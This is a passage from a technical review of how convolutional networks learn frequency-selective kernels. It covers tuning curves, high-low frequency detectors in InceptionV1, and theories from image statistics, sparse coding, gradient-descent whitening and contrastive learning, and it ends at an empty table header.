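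The eight shapes do not show how strongly the kernels pass the lowest frequencies, because Lindeberg and colleagues treat a constant added to all the weights as unimportant. They reason that the network's bias terms can compensate for it. But adding a constant to all 49 weights adds a 7×7 box blur to the output, which varies from place to place, while a bias adds the same number everywhere. A bias can therefore compensate only where the channel's local average is constant.

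### How far the surveys agree

All the studies that compare depths in ordinary convolutional networks find that the first layer favours edges and colour contrasts and that later kernels move towards blurs. The evidence is less independent than the number of studies suggests, because Frija-Altarac's study and Togawa and Jin'no's both examined VGG16 and ResNet50, and Tomasini and colleagues used a smaller VGG. In depthwise networks, the growing share of crosses with large sums also suggests a shift towards blurs, but first derivatives persist through most layers and the trend differs between architectures.

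The apparent conflict with the claim that every layer learns oriented bandpass filters is partly about terminology. Frija-Altarac counts the first derivative as low-frequency because it is among the lowest of the nine patterns. Hadji and Wildes would count it as an oriented bandpass filter because it blocks uniform areas, peaks at a period of 4 pixels and has an orientation. Many kernels lie between low-pass and bandpass. For example, a kernel with equal energy in the box blur and in one first derivative has rows proportional to −0.13, 0.58, 1.28. It looks like an edge detector but responds most strongly to uniform areas. Its response to vertical stripes is 88 percent as strong at a period of 4 pixels and 33 percent as strong when the stripes are one pixel wide.

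The evidence does not support the stronger claim that bandpass kernels predominate in every layer. The fits used to argue for it have no baseline, and the decompositions that do have one show substantial energy in the box blur, which is a lowpass filter.

All these surveys measure frequency on the grid of the channel a kernel acts on, and that grid becomes coarser with depth. In the last convolutional layers of VGG16, neighboring grid positions are 16 image pixels apart. A first derivative there responds best to a pattern that repeats every 64 image pixels, and the finest pattern the grid can represent repeats every 32. A coarse pattern in a channel may also mark where fine texture occurs in the photograph, as in the example of the striped shirt.

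## How single units respond to frequency patterns

A deep kernel acts on channels shaped by every earlier layer. To find which patterns in a photograph excite a deep unit, researchers therefore show chosen images to the whole network and record the unit's output, a method borrowed from physiology.

### Tuning curves

A tuning curve plots a unit's output against one property of the stimulus. To measure frequency tuning, an experimenter shows the network gratings of equal contrast and increasing frequency. To measure orientation tuning, the experimenter rotates the gratings instead. The experimenter records either the unit's average output over positions or its output at the centre. The central output depends on where the stripes fall, so each grating has to appear in several phases. *IRIS* (2026), a study of vision transformers, uses 720 gratings, combining 36 orientations, five frequencies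 and four phases. All the frequencies are below the Nyquist limit of the transformer's patch grid, so aliasing cannot distort the curves.

If a first-layer unit has no bias and its kernel blocks uniform areas, its tuning curve adds no information to its frequency response. With a bias, a tuning curve holds only for the contrast of the gratings used to measure it. For example, suppose a unit applies the first derivative −1, 0, 1, adds a bias of −1 and then applies ReLU. With gratings of amplitude 1, it responds to periods between 2.4 and 12 pixels. At amplitude 0.6 it responds only between 2.9 and 6.4 pixels, and at 0.5 it does not respond at all.

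Sliding a grating past a unit measures the unit's sensitivity to phase. Physiologists divide the amplitude of the part of the response that rises and falls once per cycle by the average response. For a single kernel followed by ReLU, the response is a rectified cosine. If its peak is 1, the amplitude is $1/2$ and the average is $1/\pi$, so the ratio is $\pi/2$, or about 1.57. A unit in the next layer can add the outputs of two units whose kernels are negatives of each other. The sum is $|\cos\theta|$, where $\theta$ is the grating's phase. This has no component at the grating's frequency, so the ratio drops to zero. InceptionV1's second layer contains units of this type, which respond to an edge whichever side is dark. They resemble the complex cells of the visual cortex, which prefer one orientation but respond to it in any phase.

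Preferred frequencies depend on the training images as well as the architecture. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) used gratings to measure the frequency tuning of convolutional units layer by layer in eight networks. Units preferred higher frequencies after training on sharp photographs alone than after training on a mixture of sharp and blurred ones.

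The training task also matters. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the activity of neurons in a mouse's primary visual cortex (V1). The units preferred 0.126 cycles per pixel on average, a period of about 8 pixels. This preference is broadly compatible with recordings from mice. However, networks that do the same task equally well can represent gratings differently. Two of the networks predicted the neurons' activity with correlations of about 0.53, but a linear classifier could read a grating's orientation with 78 percent accuracy from one and 61 percent from the other.

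### Comparisons with human contrast sensitivity

*Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (Tariq, Tursun and colleagues, 2020) sets out to explain why differences between two images in a classifier's internal channels match human judgements of image quality better than pixel differences do. Human contrast sensitivity, the inverse of the faintest contrast at which a person can see a grating, varies with frequency, and the paper puts its peak at 6 to 8 cycles per degree of visual angle.

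They showed pretrained classifiers gratings of fixed contrast and averaged each channel's activation over positions. To vary frequency without favouring an orientation, they used circular gratings. To vary orientation, they used straight gratings at the frequency where human sensitivity peaks. With $a$ for the average activation and $S(f)$ for human sensitivity, each channel received two scores:

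$$\mu_1=\sum_f S(f)\left|\frac{\partial a}{\partial f}\right|,\qquad \mu_2=\sum_\theta\bigl(a(\theta)-a_{\max}\bigr)^2.$$

Tariq and colleagues ranked channels by the product of two scores. The first score is high if the channel's activation changes steeply at frequencies that people see well. The second is high if the channel responds much more to one orientation than to the others. In AlexNet, VGG-16, ShuffleNet and SqueezeNet, the highest-ranked channels agreed better with human quality ratings than the lowest-ranked. On images with several distortions at once, the top tenth of channels in a single AlexNet layer also agreed better with human ratings than LPIPS, a measure fitted to human judgements. LPIPS did better on the kinds of test it was fitted to.

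These results do not establish that human-like tuning is the cause. Doubling a channel's activations doubles the first score and quadruples the second, so the product rises eightfold with no change in tuning. The ranking may therefore partly select channels that are more active. It could also miss a channel that is selective for orientation at some other frequency, a gap that Webster and De Valois had criticised in early recordings from neurons.

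*Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues, 2019) compared whole networks with human vision. The networks removed noise, blur or both from photographs, so their output was an image. For 2,046 photographs, Gomez-Villa and colleagues divided the output's spectrum by the input's, separately for light-dark, red-green and yellow-blue contrast. The denoising networks were low-pass. The deblurring networks amplified high frequencies and preserved low ones, and the networks trained on both tasks combined the two patterns. The paper found the resulting ratios similar to human contrast sensitivity, which covers a wider range of frequencies for brightness than for colour.

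A single frequency curve describes a network well only if the network is nearly linear. A linear approximation explained about 95 percent of the response of the small networks, which had two or four hidden layers, but only 40 percent for a 17-layer denoiser. When a patch has a coloured surround, people see the patch's colour as shifted away from the surround's. In the small networks it shifted towards the surround's colour, because their low-pass colour filter blurs the surround into the patch. The frequency curves follow from the task of restoring an image, so they are weak evidence about the units of a classifier.

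### High-low frequency detectors

Some units respond to a change in frequency from one place to another. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes 15 of them in mixed3a, the fourth layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to fine texture on one side of its receptive field and smooth variation on the other.

Three kinds of evidence support this description. The first is feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to increase one unit's output. The resulting images had a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. This contrast remained when the procedure also rewarded variety among the images, so probably no unrelated pattern activates the units as strongly.

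Schubert and colleagues also collected the training photographs that activated a unit most strongly. Many showed a sharply focused, textured object against a blurred background, such as the mesh of a microphone or the head feathers of a hummingbird. Others showed a change of texture with no object edge, such as where the text of a watermark began, so the units do not detect only object boundaries. But a focused object usually differs from its background in colour and brightness as well, so photographs alone cannot show that frequency causes the response.

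Schubert and colleagues made synthetic images with a high-frequency pattern beside a low-frequency one, then rotated the arrangement and varied the ratio of the two frequencies. Each of the 15 units responded to a limited range of orientations, and together they covered all 360 degrees. A half turn swaps the high- and low-frequency sides of these images, whereas an ordinary grating looks the same after a half turn.

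Entezari and Bair (2019), in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, had already described similar units in the second layer of AlexNet. They showed the network 362 simple shapes at seven levels of blur and looked for units that preferred an intermediate level. Of the layer's 256 units, 28 passed a loose test and seven passed a strict one, but only one of those seven detected a boundary between sharp and blurred regions. They then examined the photographic patches that most excited and most suppressed each unit, and judged by eye that 36 units mainly detected such boundaries and another 16 partly did. The tests with shapes had missed most of these units because blurring a whole shape can raise the response from one side of a unit's receptive field while lowering it from the other.

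### How InceptionV1 builds the detectors

The high-low detectors use a bandpass kernel, a ReLU and then a second kernel, the same sequence that separated the striped shirt from the plain wall.

The weights analysed by Schubert and colleagues suggest that the network produces the detectors' orientation by placing units without such an orientation side by side, rather than by combining units that already respond to an oriented change of texture. For one detector, mixed3a 110, most of the strong inputs from the layer below (conv2d2) either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the reverse. The inputs fall into the same two groups for every high-low detector, and only the spatial arrangement differs.

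To check the grouping, they factorised the weights. If $W_d(c,x,y)$ is the weight from input unit $c$ at position $(x,y)$ to detector $d$, the factorisation looks for

$$W_d(c,x,y)\approx h_c\,P_d(x,y)+l_c\,Q_d(x,y),\qquad h_c,\,l_c\ge 0.$$

The numbers $h_c$ and $l_c$ measure how strongly each input unit belongs to the two groups. The maps $P_d$ and $Q_d$, whose values can be positive or negative, describe where each group excites or inhibits the detector. Feature visualisation produced a generic fine texture for one group and a generic coarse texture for the other. When Schubert and colleagues showed the network single-frequency patterns at different orientations, the first group responded to high frequencies and the second to low ones, mostly regardless of orientation.

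The two spatial maps were nearly opposite, so $Q_d$ is approximately $-P_d$. Writing $H$ and $L$ for the weighted outputs of the high- and low-frequency groups, the detector's output is then roughly

$$r_d=\max\Bigl(0,\ b+\sum_{x,y}P_d(x,y)\,[H(x,y)-L(x,y)]\Bigr),$$

where $b$ is the bias. If the positive and negative parts of $P_d$ balance, a texture that fills the receptive field cancels out, because $H$ and $L$ have the same values on both sides. Such a unit would have a flat tuning curve for ordinary gratings, however selective it is for a boundary between two of them.

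Between conv2d2 and mixed3a, a 1×1 convolution reduces the number of channels, and a 3×3 convolution follows. For the factorisation, Schubert and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights and ignored the ReLU between them. If an intermediate channel computes $H-2L$ and then applies ReLU, the multiplied weights predict that raising $L$ by 1 always lowers the channel's output by 2, but when $H$ is zero the output is already zero and cannot fall. For inputs from two layers down, the method ignores further nonlinear steps, and Schubert and colleagues accept that it approximates the network's behaviour poorly. The responses to synthetic images avoid this problem because those images pass through the complete network.

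Squeezing the weights through a few channels may also help them separate neatly into two groups, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because similar groups appeared in networks without the narrow step. The separation is also imperfect. The high-frequency group responds weakly to bright green and magenta, and one of its members, conv2d2 181, itself detects a contrast between textures.

### Boundary detection in later layers and other networks

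The next layer, mixed3b, uses the high-low frequency detectors mainly to find object boundaries. Of the 20 units there with the largest combined weights from these detectors, eight help detect boundaries. The rest include units for curves, bumps and textures. Besides changes in frequency, the boundary units use brightness edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines.

Most boundary units ignore which side has the finer texture. Unit 345, for example, detects vertical boundaries and receives strong positive weights from high-low detectors of both polarities. Negative weights suppress a unit when a boundary appears where the object should continue. All this evidence comes from the weights. Removing the high-low detectors and measuring how well the boundary units still work would be a more direct test.

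Schubert and colleagues found similar detectors in three other networks:

| Network | Layer | Depth (% of layers) |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33 |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | 29 |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33 |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29 |

The agreement in depth is less precise than it looks, at least for AlexNet. If its second layer is at 29 percent of the network's depth, its first is at about 14 percent and its third at about 43 percent, so no other layer could have been close to the same depth. The fact that all four networks contain the detectors is stronger evidence that they are a common solution. A version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places, instead of ImageNet, also contained candidate detectors for three orientations.

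### Similar neurons in mouse visual cortex

Entezari and Bair predicted that the visual cortex would contain such cells, and later recordings from mice support this prediction. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, recorded neurons in V1 while mice viewed 5,100 photographs, then trained convolutional networks to predict the responses. For each neuron, they used the model to generate 20 images that differed as much as possible while keeping the predicted response to at least 85 percent of its maximum. When the same mice viewed these images, the neuron's response was 75 percent of its response to its best image.

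In many neurons, one part of the receptive field responded to almost any crop of a particular texture, while the other required a fixed pattern. Images with this two-part structure produced 86 percent of the response to the original sets, compared with 31 percent for images that used texture throughout. In 77 percent of neurons, the texture part responded to higher frequencies than the fixed part did. Ding and colleagues note the close parallel with high-low frequency detectors.

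They also filled the objects and backgrounds of bird photographs with different gratings. The model predicted that 99 percent of neurons would respond most to a crop containing a boundary, and that 39 percent would prefer a boundary where only the frequency differs. Simulated simple cells mostly preferred a single grating. The mice never saw these images, so the preference for boundaries is a convolutional model's prediction, whereas recordings directly support the two-part receptive fields. The match with InceptionV1 is also incomplete, because the low-frequency side of a mouse neuron needs one particular pattern, while the low-frequency group in InceptionV1 responds to coarse patterns in general.

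### Units that mix several features

A unit can respond to several unrelated things, which makes any single label for it misleading. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by assigning each feature to a combination of units. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those features. It approximates the vector $x$ of all the units' activations at one position as

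$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where each $d_i$ is a fixed combination of units and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature. Training penalises the total strength, so only a few features are active at a time.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's first five layers. Unit 376 in mixed3b is a boundary detector that receives input from high-low frequency detectors, but it prefers boundaries with fur on one side. The autoencoder separated it into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one. Gorton also found detectors for curve orientations that no single unit covers. These are selected examples, and Gorton did not analyse the high-low frequency detectors, although the mixed3a autoencoder covered the 3×3 branch that contains them. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse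 autoencoders*, extended the method to the five layers after mixed3b.

An autoencoder's features depend partly on its settings. Gorton examined a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into two single-curve features but also kept a double-curve feature. The double-curve feature weakened as the penalty increased, which suggests it was a failure of the method.

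*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) raises a broader objection, also based on InceptionV1's curve detectors. Both the units and the autoencoder's features split the range of curve orientations into separate pieces. A method that groups directions into blocks recovered the full circle of orientations as one feature, in which each angle is a position on the circle. The 15 high-low detectors also cover a full circle, so they too may be samples of one continuous variable.

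## Image statistics or convolution: why oriented bandpass kernels are learned

The first layer of a trained convolutional network often learns striped kernels that resemble the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex. One explanation is that photographs contain edges and textures at many scales, which oriented bandpass kernels are well suited to detect. Another is that convolution preserves waves whatever the images contain, so wavelike kernels are natural for a network to learn. The two explanations lead to different predictions for networks without convolution and for images without edges, and researchers have tested both cases.

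### The power spectrum of photographs

In *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells*, Field (1987) analysed six photographs of natural scenes from England and Greece. Averaged over all orientations, amplitude fell roughly as $1/f$, where $f$ is spatial frequency, so power fell roughly as $1/f^2$. He lists a field of grass and the night sky as likely exceptions.

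A $1/f^2$ spectrum is what one would expect if images looked statistically alike at every viewing distance. Stepping back from a scene shrinks every pattern and so raises its frequency. For the contrast energy in a band to stay the same, the energy between $f$ and $2f$ must not depend on $f$. Gratings of overall frequency $f$ lie on a ring of circumference $2\pi f$ in the plane of frequencies, so with a power spectrum $g(f)=k/f^2$ the energy in one octave is

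$$\int_f^{2f}\frac{k}{s^2}\,2\pi s\,ds=2\pi k\ln 2,$$

which is the same for every octave. In a later review, Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, called this invariance to scale perhaps their most notable property.

Whitening rescales frequencies so that each contributes equal variance over the dataset. For images with $1/f^2$ power, the amplitude gain must rise in proportion to frequency, as that of a first derivative does. Take the difference between horizontal neighbours and the difference between vertical neighbours. Their squared responses add up to

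$$4\sin^2\tfrac u2+4\sin^2\tfrac v2=4-2\cos u-2\cos v,$$

which is exactly the magnitude of the four-neighbour Laplacian's response. At low frequencies it is close to $\omega^2$, and multiplying it by a power of $k/\omega^2$ gives a constant. The Laplacian's own squared response is close to $\omega^4$, so its output has power proportional to $\omega^2$ and over-weights fine detail.

In an image with exactly $1/f^2$ power, vertical stripes with a period of 32 pixels have 256 times the power of those with a period of 2 pixels. The pair of differences reduces this ratio to about 2.5. Applying the Laplacian instead gives the finer stripes 42 times the power of the coarser ones.

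The spectrum therefore gives a reason to prefer gradients to Laplacians, but it only weakly constrains the shape of individual kernels. A single unoriented kernel can whiten an image if its gain rises with frequency, and so can a bank of gratings, each scaled for its frequency.

### Sparse coding

Principal component analysis, which also uses only the covariances between pixels, finds the directions in which image patches vary most. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) applied it to 8×8-pixel patches of natural scenes. The components spread over the whole patch, and few resembled the receptive fields of cortical cells. Noise with the same power spectrum but random phases gave components that looked identical. The first few components were oriented, but only because each combined a few low frequencies.

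Their alternative, sparse coding, looks for a set of patterns $\phi_i$ from which any patch can be assembled using only a few at a time. Learning minimises

$$\sum_{x,y}\Bigl[X(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\phi_i(x,y)\Bigr]^2+\lambda\sum_i S(a_i/\sigma),$$

where $S$ is a penalty such as $S(a)=\log(1+a^2)$. For the same total energy, the penalty is lower when a few coefficients $a_i$ are large than when many are moderate.

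Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16×16-pixel patches from ten photographs. Most became localised, oriented and bandpass, with an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves. The model contains no convolution. Each pattern has its own weight for every pixel of the patch, and the objective has no term for position, orientation or frequency.

The patterns the method learned depended on the training images. It learned single pixels from artificial images made by summing a few isolated pixels, gratings from sums of a few gratings, and Gabor patterns from sums of a few Gabor patterns. Photographs contain short contours whose frequency components line up in phase, and the localised patterns learned from photographs reflect that structure.

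Sparseness made the learned kernels localized and oriented, but the balance between frequencies came from whitening the images beforehand. Olshausen and Field multiplied each amplitude by its frequency and removed the finest detail, because otherwise the low frequencies would have dominated the squared error.

Field had found a related reason for moderate bandwidths. He coded the six photographs with banks of Gabor filters and measured how much of the total variance a small fraction of the filters, the most active ones, carried. Their share was largest when the bandwidth was between 0.5 and 1.5 octaves. The broadest filters did best on an image of scattered points, and the narrowest did best on a sum of ten gratings.

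Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for projections of the data that are as statistically independent as possible, gives a similar result. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) compares ICA filters for photographic patches with AlexNet's first-layer kernels and finds them alike. Both methods have an explicit goal that favours such filters, whereas a classifier's only explicit goal is to predict labels.

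### Local kernels in fully connected networks

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, removed both the convolution and the sparseness penalty. Their network had 100 hidden units, each connected to every pixel of a 28×28 image, and learned to distinguish two classes of synthetic images. The images began as smooth Gaussian noise, with brightness staying similar over longer distances in one class than in the other. A saturating function then pushed the pixels towards two extreme values, which created sharp edges.

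The network classified more than 98 percent of the images correctly. About half of its units developed weights concentrated in a small region, and the other half developed weights that oscillated finely across the whole image. In a one-dimensional version, the local weight patterns covered the input evenly and closely resembled the kernels of a convolutional network trained on the same task.

The control experiment used Gaussian images with the same covariance in each class, and therefore the same power spectrum, but no sharp edges. Accuracy was only slightly lower, but no unit became local. The weights turned into sums of a few waves that filled the image.

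These waves come from the data, not from convolution, which the network does not perform. If an image's statistics are the same at every position, the covariance between two pixels depends only on the offset between them. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are then Fourier waves, for the same reason that a convolution's are. Learning that depends only on this covariance handles each frequency separately.

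Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out what makes the weights local. For a single ReLU unit early in training, they derived

$$\frac2\tau\frac{dw}{dt}=\varphi\!\left(\frac{\Sigma_1w}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_1w}}\right)-(\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)\,w,$$

where $w$ holds the weights, $\tau$ sets the time scale, $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the two classes' covariance matrices, and $\varphi$ acts on each entry. For Gaussian pixels, $\varphi$ is a straight line, so the equation never mixes frequencies and the unit settles on a wave. If $\varphi$ curves upwards, regions where the weights are already large grow disproportionately fast, and one bump wins.

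The curve depends mainly on the excess kurtosis of a pixel's brightness, which is its fourth moment divided by the squared variance, minus 3. Excess kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian and −2 for a pixel that takes two values equally often. In simulations, sufficiently negative excess kurtosis produced local weights, and positive excess kurtosis produced oscillations. For one two-valued dataset, the equation predicted the exact position of the bump in 26 of 28 runs.

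This theory explains only locality, since the units developed no preference for orientation. Independent component analysis found local filters even on data with strongly positive kurtosis, where the networks did not. The images are also far simpler than photographs, and Ingrosso and Goldt note that fully connected networks trained to classify real images do not develop a convolutional structure by themselves. Edges can produce local weights without convolution, but ordinary training on photographs seems to require a convolutional architecture to produce them.

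### The argument from eigenfunctions

Hadji and Wildes propose that the architecture is enough. Their argument starts from the fact that complex waves are the eigenfunctions (eigenvectors) of convolution. Waves extend over the whole image, however, and a network needs to know where things are. The next step is therefore to multiply the wave by a window $w$ that fades with distance from its centre. Measuring how much of frequency $u_c$ an image contains near each position then amounts, up to a phase, to the convolution

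$$X*\bigl(w(x)\,e^{iu_c\cdot x}\bigr).$$

This kernel is an oriented bandpass filter, and with a Gaussian window it is a Gabor filter.

Hadji and Wildes also assume that a network improves its representation by spanning as much of the data as it can. Because they hold that windowed waves can span any input locally, they conclude that networks should learn such kernels in every convolutional layer, whatever the training images or the learning algorithm.

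Complex sinusoids are eigenfunctions of convolution with any kernel, whether it is a blur, a Laplacian or nine random weights, and the kernel's own weights need not resemble them. Windowed sinusoids are a good way to measure local frequency, but this does not show that a classifier needs to measure it.

The conclusion therefore rests on the premise about spanning, which is too weak to support it. The nine 3×3 kernels that each have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere span all 3×3 kernels. They are perfectly local and lose no information, but each passes all frequencies equally. Waves differ from these kernels because different frequencies are uncorrelated in images with the same statistics everywhere, so units tuned to different frequencies do not duplicate each other. This lack of correlation is a property of the data, and it matters only if the objective penalizes duplication.

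The kernel fits offered as evidence for the prediction have no baseline for comparison. The prediction also fails outright on the two-pixel task of Tomasini and colleagues, which produced nearly flat kernels.

### Linsker's filters from noise

In simulations published in 1986 as *From basic network principles to neural architecture*, Ralph Linsker found that cells selective for orientation emerged in a multilayer network without any input from the environment. The network used a Hebb-type learning rule, which strengthens connections between cells whose activity is correlated. Hadji and Wildes cite this result as evidence against the idea that photographs are responsible for oriented filters.

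This is good evidence that oriented filters can be learned without photographs. It is weaker evidence for the argument from eigenfunctions, because the deeper layers did not learn from unstructured noise. Each cell adds up the activity of many nearby cells in the layer below, and neighbouring cells share many of these inputs. Random activity in the first layer therefore becomes smooth, correlated activity in the next, and the learning rule responds to those correlations. Each cell also has its own connections, whereas the cells in a convolutional layer share one kernel.

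The type of filter also depends on constants in the learning rule, so the architecture alone does not determine it. *Emergence of radial orientation selectivity*, a mathematical analysis of the same network, recounts a result by David MacKay and Kenneth Miller. They showed that, depending on these constants, cells in the third layer can develop either an unoriented filter, with a centre and an opposing surround, or an oriented one, with two opposing lobes.

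### Whitening as a by-product of gradient descent

Classifiers might learn bandpass kernels because such kernels help them recognise objects. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (Chowers and Weiss, 2022) tested this idea by measuring the combined energy of all first-layer kernels along each principal component of the image patches, which is roughly the layer's sensitivity to each frequency. This profile peaked at intermediate frequencies. For VGG11 networks trained on the same dataset from different starting weights, the profiles had correlations of 0.97 or more.

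Usefulness for recognition did not explain this consistency. Deep VGG networks with a frozen, random first layer performed as well on CIFAR-10 as those with a trained one. Networks trained on random labels, which leave no object category to learn, developed nearly the same profile as those trained on true labels (correlations between 0.90 and 0.96).

Chowers and Weiss traced the profile to gradient descent. They analysed a linear network with one convolutional layer followed by averaging, and assumed that labels are uncorrelated with individual patch components. If $\lambda_i^2$ is the variance of the training patches along component $i$, then after $t$ steps of size $\eta$ from a very small start, the energy profile is

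$$e_i\propto\frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t}{\lambda_i}.$$

For components with high variance, the power in the numerator soon vanishes, leaving $1/\lambda_i$, which is exact whitening. For components with low variance, the numerator is about $t\eta\lambda_i^2$, so the profile is proportional to $\lambda_i$ and these components still have little weight in the kernels. The profile peaks between these regimes, where $\eta\lambda_i^2t$ is about 1.26. With a $1/f^2$ spectrum, the peak frequency therefore grows as the square root of the number of steps.

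The formula's correlation with the profiles of real, nonlinear networks was 0.9 or higher, although Chowers and Weiss chose the number of steps to fit those profiles. As a stronger test, they amplified one component in every training image, and the learned profile changed as the formula predicted. When they instead relabelled the images by each image's energy in one component, true and random labels no longer gave the same profile.

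The profile sums energy over all kernels, so it cannot show their individual shapes. For example, a set of single-pixel kernels and a set of equally strong gratings both have a flat profile. The theory explains why the first layer as a whole is bandpass, but not why individual kernels look like Gabor filters.

### When sinusoids are the best kernels

A more recent theory predicts individual kernels. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (Torralba and Weiss, 2026) studies networks that learn without labels through contrastive learning. This method alters each image slightly with augmentations such as cropping or blurring. It then trains the network to give two versions of the same image similar representations and different images dissimilar ones.

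For an image $X$, an augmentation $T$ and a representation $y$, they minimise

$$t\,E\|y(TX)-y(X)\|^2-\tfrac12\log\det(\Sigma_y+\epsilon I)-\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\bigl[\Sigma_y(\Sigma_y+\epsilon I)^{-1}\bigr],$$

where $\Sigma_y$ is the covariance of the representation, $t$ is a constant and $\epsilon=1/(2t)$. The first term penalises changes caused by the augmentation. The other two reward spreading different images apart. With the total variance fixed at 1, they are smallest when the representation has the same variance in every direction, meaning that it is white. If $y$ has a Gaussian distribution and the training batches are very large, this loss equals the standard contrastive loss up to a constant.

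The theory assumes stationary images, whose statistics are the same at every position. As such images grow larger, their Fourier coefficients approach independent Gaussian variables. In this limit, the power $|\hat X(k)|^2$ at frequency $k$ has variance $g(k)^2$, where $g(k)$ is the expected power. Torralba and Weiss found that these properties hold approximately for both CIFAR-10 and synthetic noise.

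They first considered shifts with wrap-around, changes in brightness and contrast, and a blur that removes all frequencies above a cutoff. For these augmentations, an optimal representation is

$$y_i=\frac{|\hat X(k_i)|^2}{g(k_i)}$$

for any chosen set of frequencies above zero and below the cutoff, with the whole vector then scaled to unit length. A shift changes only the phases, which the squared magnitude ignores. Brightness affects only the zero frequency, the final scaling cancels contrast, and the blur leaves the chosen frequencies alone, so the first term of the loss is zero. Dividing by $g(k_i)$ gives every entry a variance of 1, and the entries are independent, so the representation is also white.

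A small network can compute this. It convolves the image with sinusoidal kernels, squares the results, averages each channel over all positions and applies a linear layer with weights $w_{ic}$. For any kernels $K_c$ and an image with $N$ pixels, its output is

$$y_i=\sum_k|\hat X(k)|^2\,\frac1N\sum_c w_{ic}\,|\hat K_c(k)|^2.$$

The network therefore responds only to the image's power spectrum. It cannot distinguish an edge from a texture with the same spectrum, so it cannot use the phase alignment that leads sparse coding to learn local patterns. This limit comes from the squaring and the average over the whole image, not from convolution alone.

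### Choosing frequencies by waterfilling

Any set of frequencies is equally good for those easy augmentations, which gives no reason to expect a useful representation. Adding noise to the images makes some frequencies better than others. The cost of frequency $k$, written $\lambda_k$ here (no longer a patch component), is the average squared change in its measured power between two noisy versions, relative to that power's variance. For noise of variance $\sigma^2$,

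$$\lambda_k\propto\frac{2\sigma^2}{g(k)}+\frac{\sigma^4}{g(k)^2},$$

so weak frequencies cost more. The optimal weights follow from an algorithm called waterfilling, which hands out the total variance of 1 in small portions. If frequency $k$ has received $P_k$ so far, the next portion goes to whichever frequency has the lowest value of

$$\lambda_k-r_k-r_k^2,\qquad r_k=\frac{\epsilon}{P_k+\epsilon}.$$

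For example, let $\epsilon=1/2$ and let three frequencies have penalties of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.5. Variance is added alternately to the first two until each has half of the total, when their value is $0.1-0.5-0.25=-0.65$. The third starts at $1.5-1-1=-0.5$, which is still higher, so it receives none.

This is partial whitening, since the network approximately equalises the stronger frequencies and discards the weakest. To give frequency $k$ a variance of $P_k$, the network must multiply its power by $\sqrt{P_k}/g(k)$. With a $1/f^2$ spectrum, this factor grows as $f^2$ until $P_k$ falls to zero, so the sensitivity peaks at middle frequencies. In the frequency plane, the sensitivity forms a ring on synthetic noise and a diamond on CIFAR-10.

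### Nine datasets and one exception

Torralba and Weiss then trained such networks by gradient descent, with 256 kernels of 11×11 pixels and a 32-dimensional output. The nine datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and six synthetic ones. The synthetic images were either noise with various power laws or "dead leaves", which are piles of overlapping simple shapes. Most runs used greyscale images, and the augmentation was a random crop of fixed size.

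The networks learned sinusoids on all nine datasets. Unlike Gabor filters, these sinusoids do not fade towards the kernel's edges. Replacing the squaring with ReLU gave similar kernels, and the network's sensitivity was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the expected power, as the theory predicts for ReLU. With colour images, each sinusoid responded to only one of three contrasts: light-dark, red-green or blue-yellow. The networks learned sinusoids even from centred photographs of faces, whose statistics vary with position, probably because averaging over the whole image discards position.

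Most other augmentations also produced kernels that were sinusoids or sums of a few sinusoids. Horizontal mirroring, for instance, produced kernels that combine a grating with its mirror image.

The exception was a set of augmentations from contrastive learning that mirror the image, distort its colours nonlinearly and crop it to a random size and shape. With these, the kernels became much more localised. Torralba and Weiss suggest that the responses of local kernels change less under these augmentations. The random crop size makes this plausible, because enlarging a crop lowers the frequency of every pattern in it. An 11-pixel cosine kernel with a period of 5 pixels gives only a sixth of its peak response when enlargement stretches a pattern's period from 5 to 10 pixels. The three-weight first derivative is more local and has a broader band, and it keeps 62 percent of its response under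 the same change.

Nearest-neighbour classification of CIFAR-10 images was more accurate with the learned representations than with those from random weights, and whitening accounted for most of the gain. Torralba and Weiss projected the images onto their 32 strongest principal components and divided each component by roughly its standard deviation. This linear method has no convolution and is not invariant to any of the augmentations, yet it reached 47 percent accuracy, comparable to the ReLU networks trained with most augmentations. The networks trained with state-of-the-art augmentations were again the exception, and their local kernels captured something beyond whitening.

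Sinusoidal kernels are not the only optimum, because with enough channels the linear layer can combine fixed kernels of other shapes to give the same output. Torralba and Weiss found that when the linear layer starts with large random weights, gradient descent hardly changes those weights and adjusts the kernels instead. They proved that sinusoids are the only solution if the linear layer is a fixed orthogonal matrix with as many outputs as there are kernels. In one experiment with random crops, the network moved to higher frequencies as training went on, and accuracy peaked near epoch 100 although the loss kept falling.

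### What data, architecture and objective contribute

Few experiments change one ingredient and hold the others nearly constant, but those that do are more informative than the general arguments.

| Source | Ingredient changed | Effect on the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
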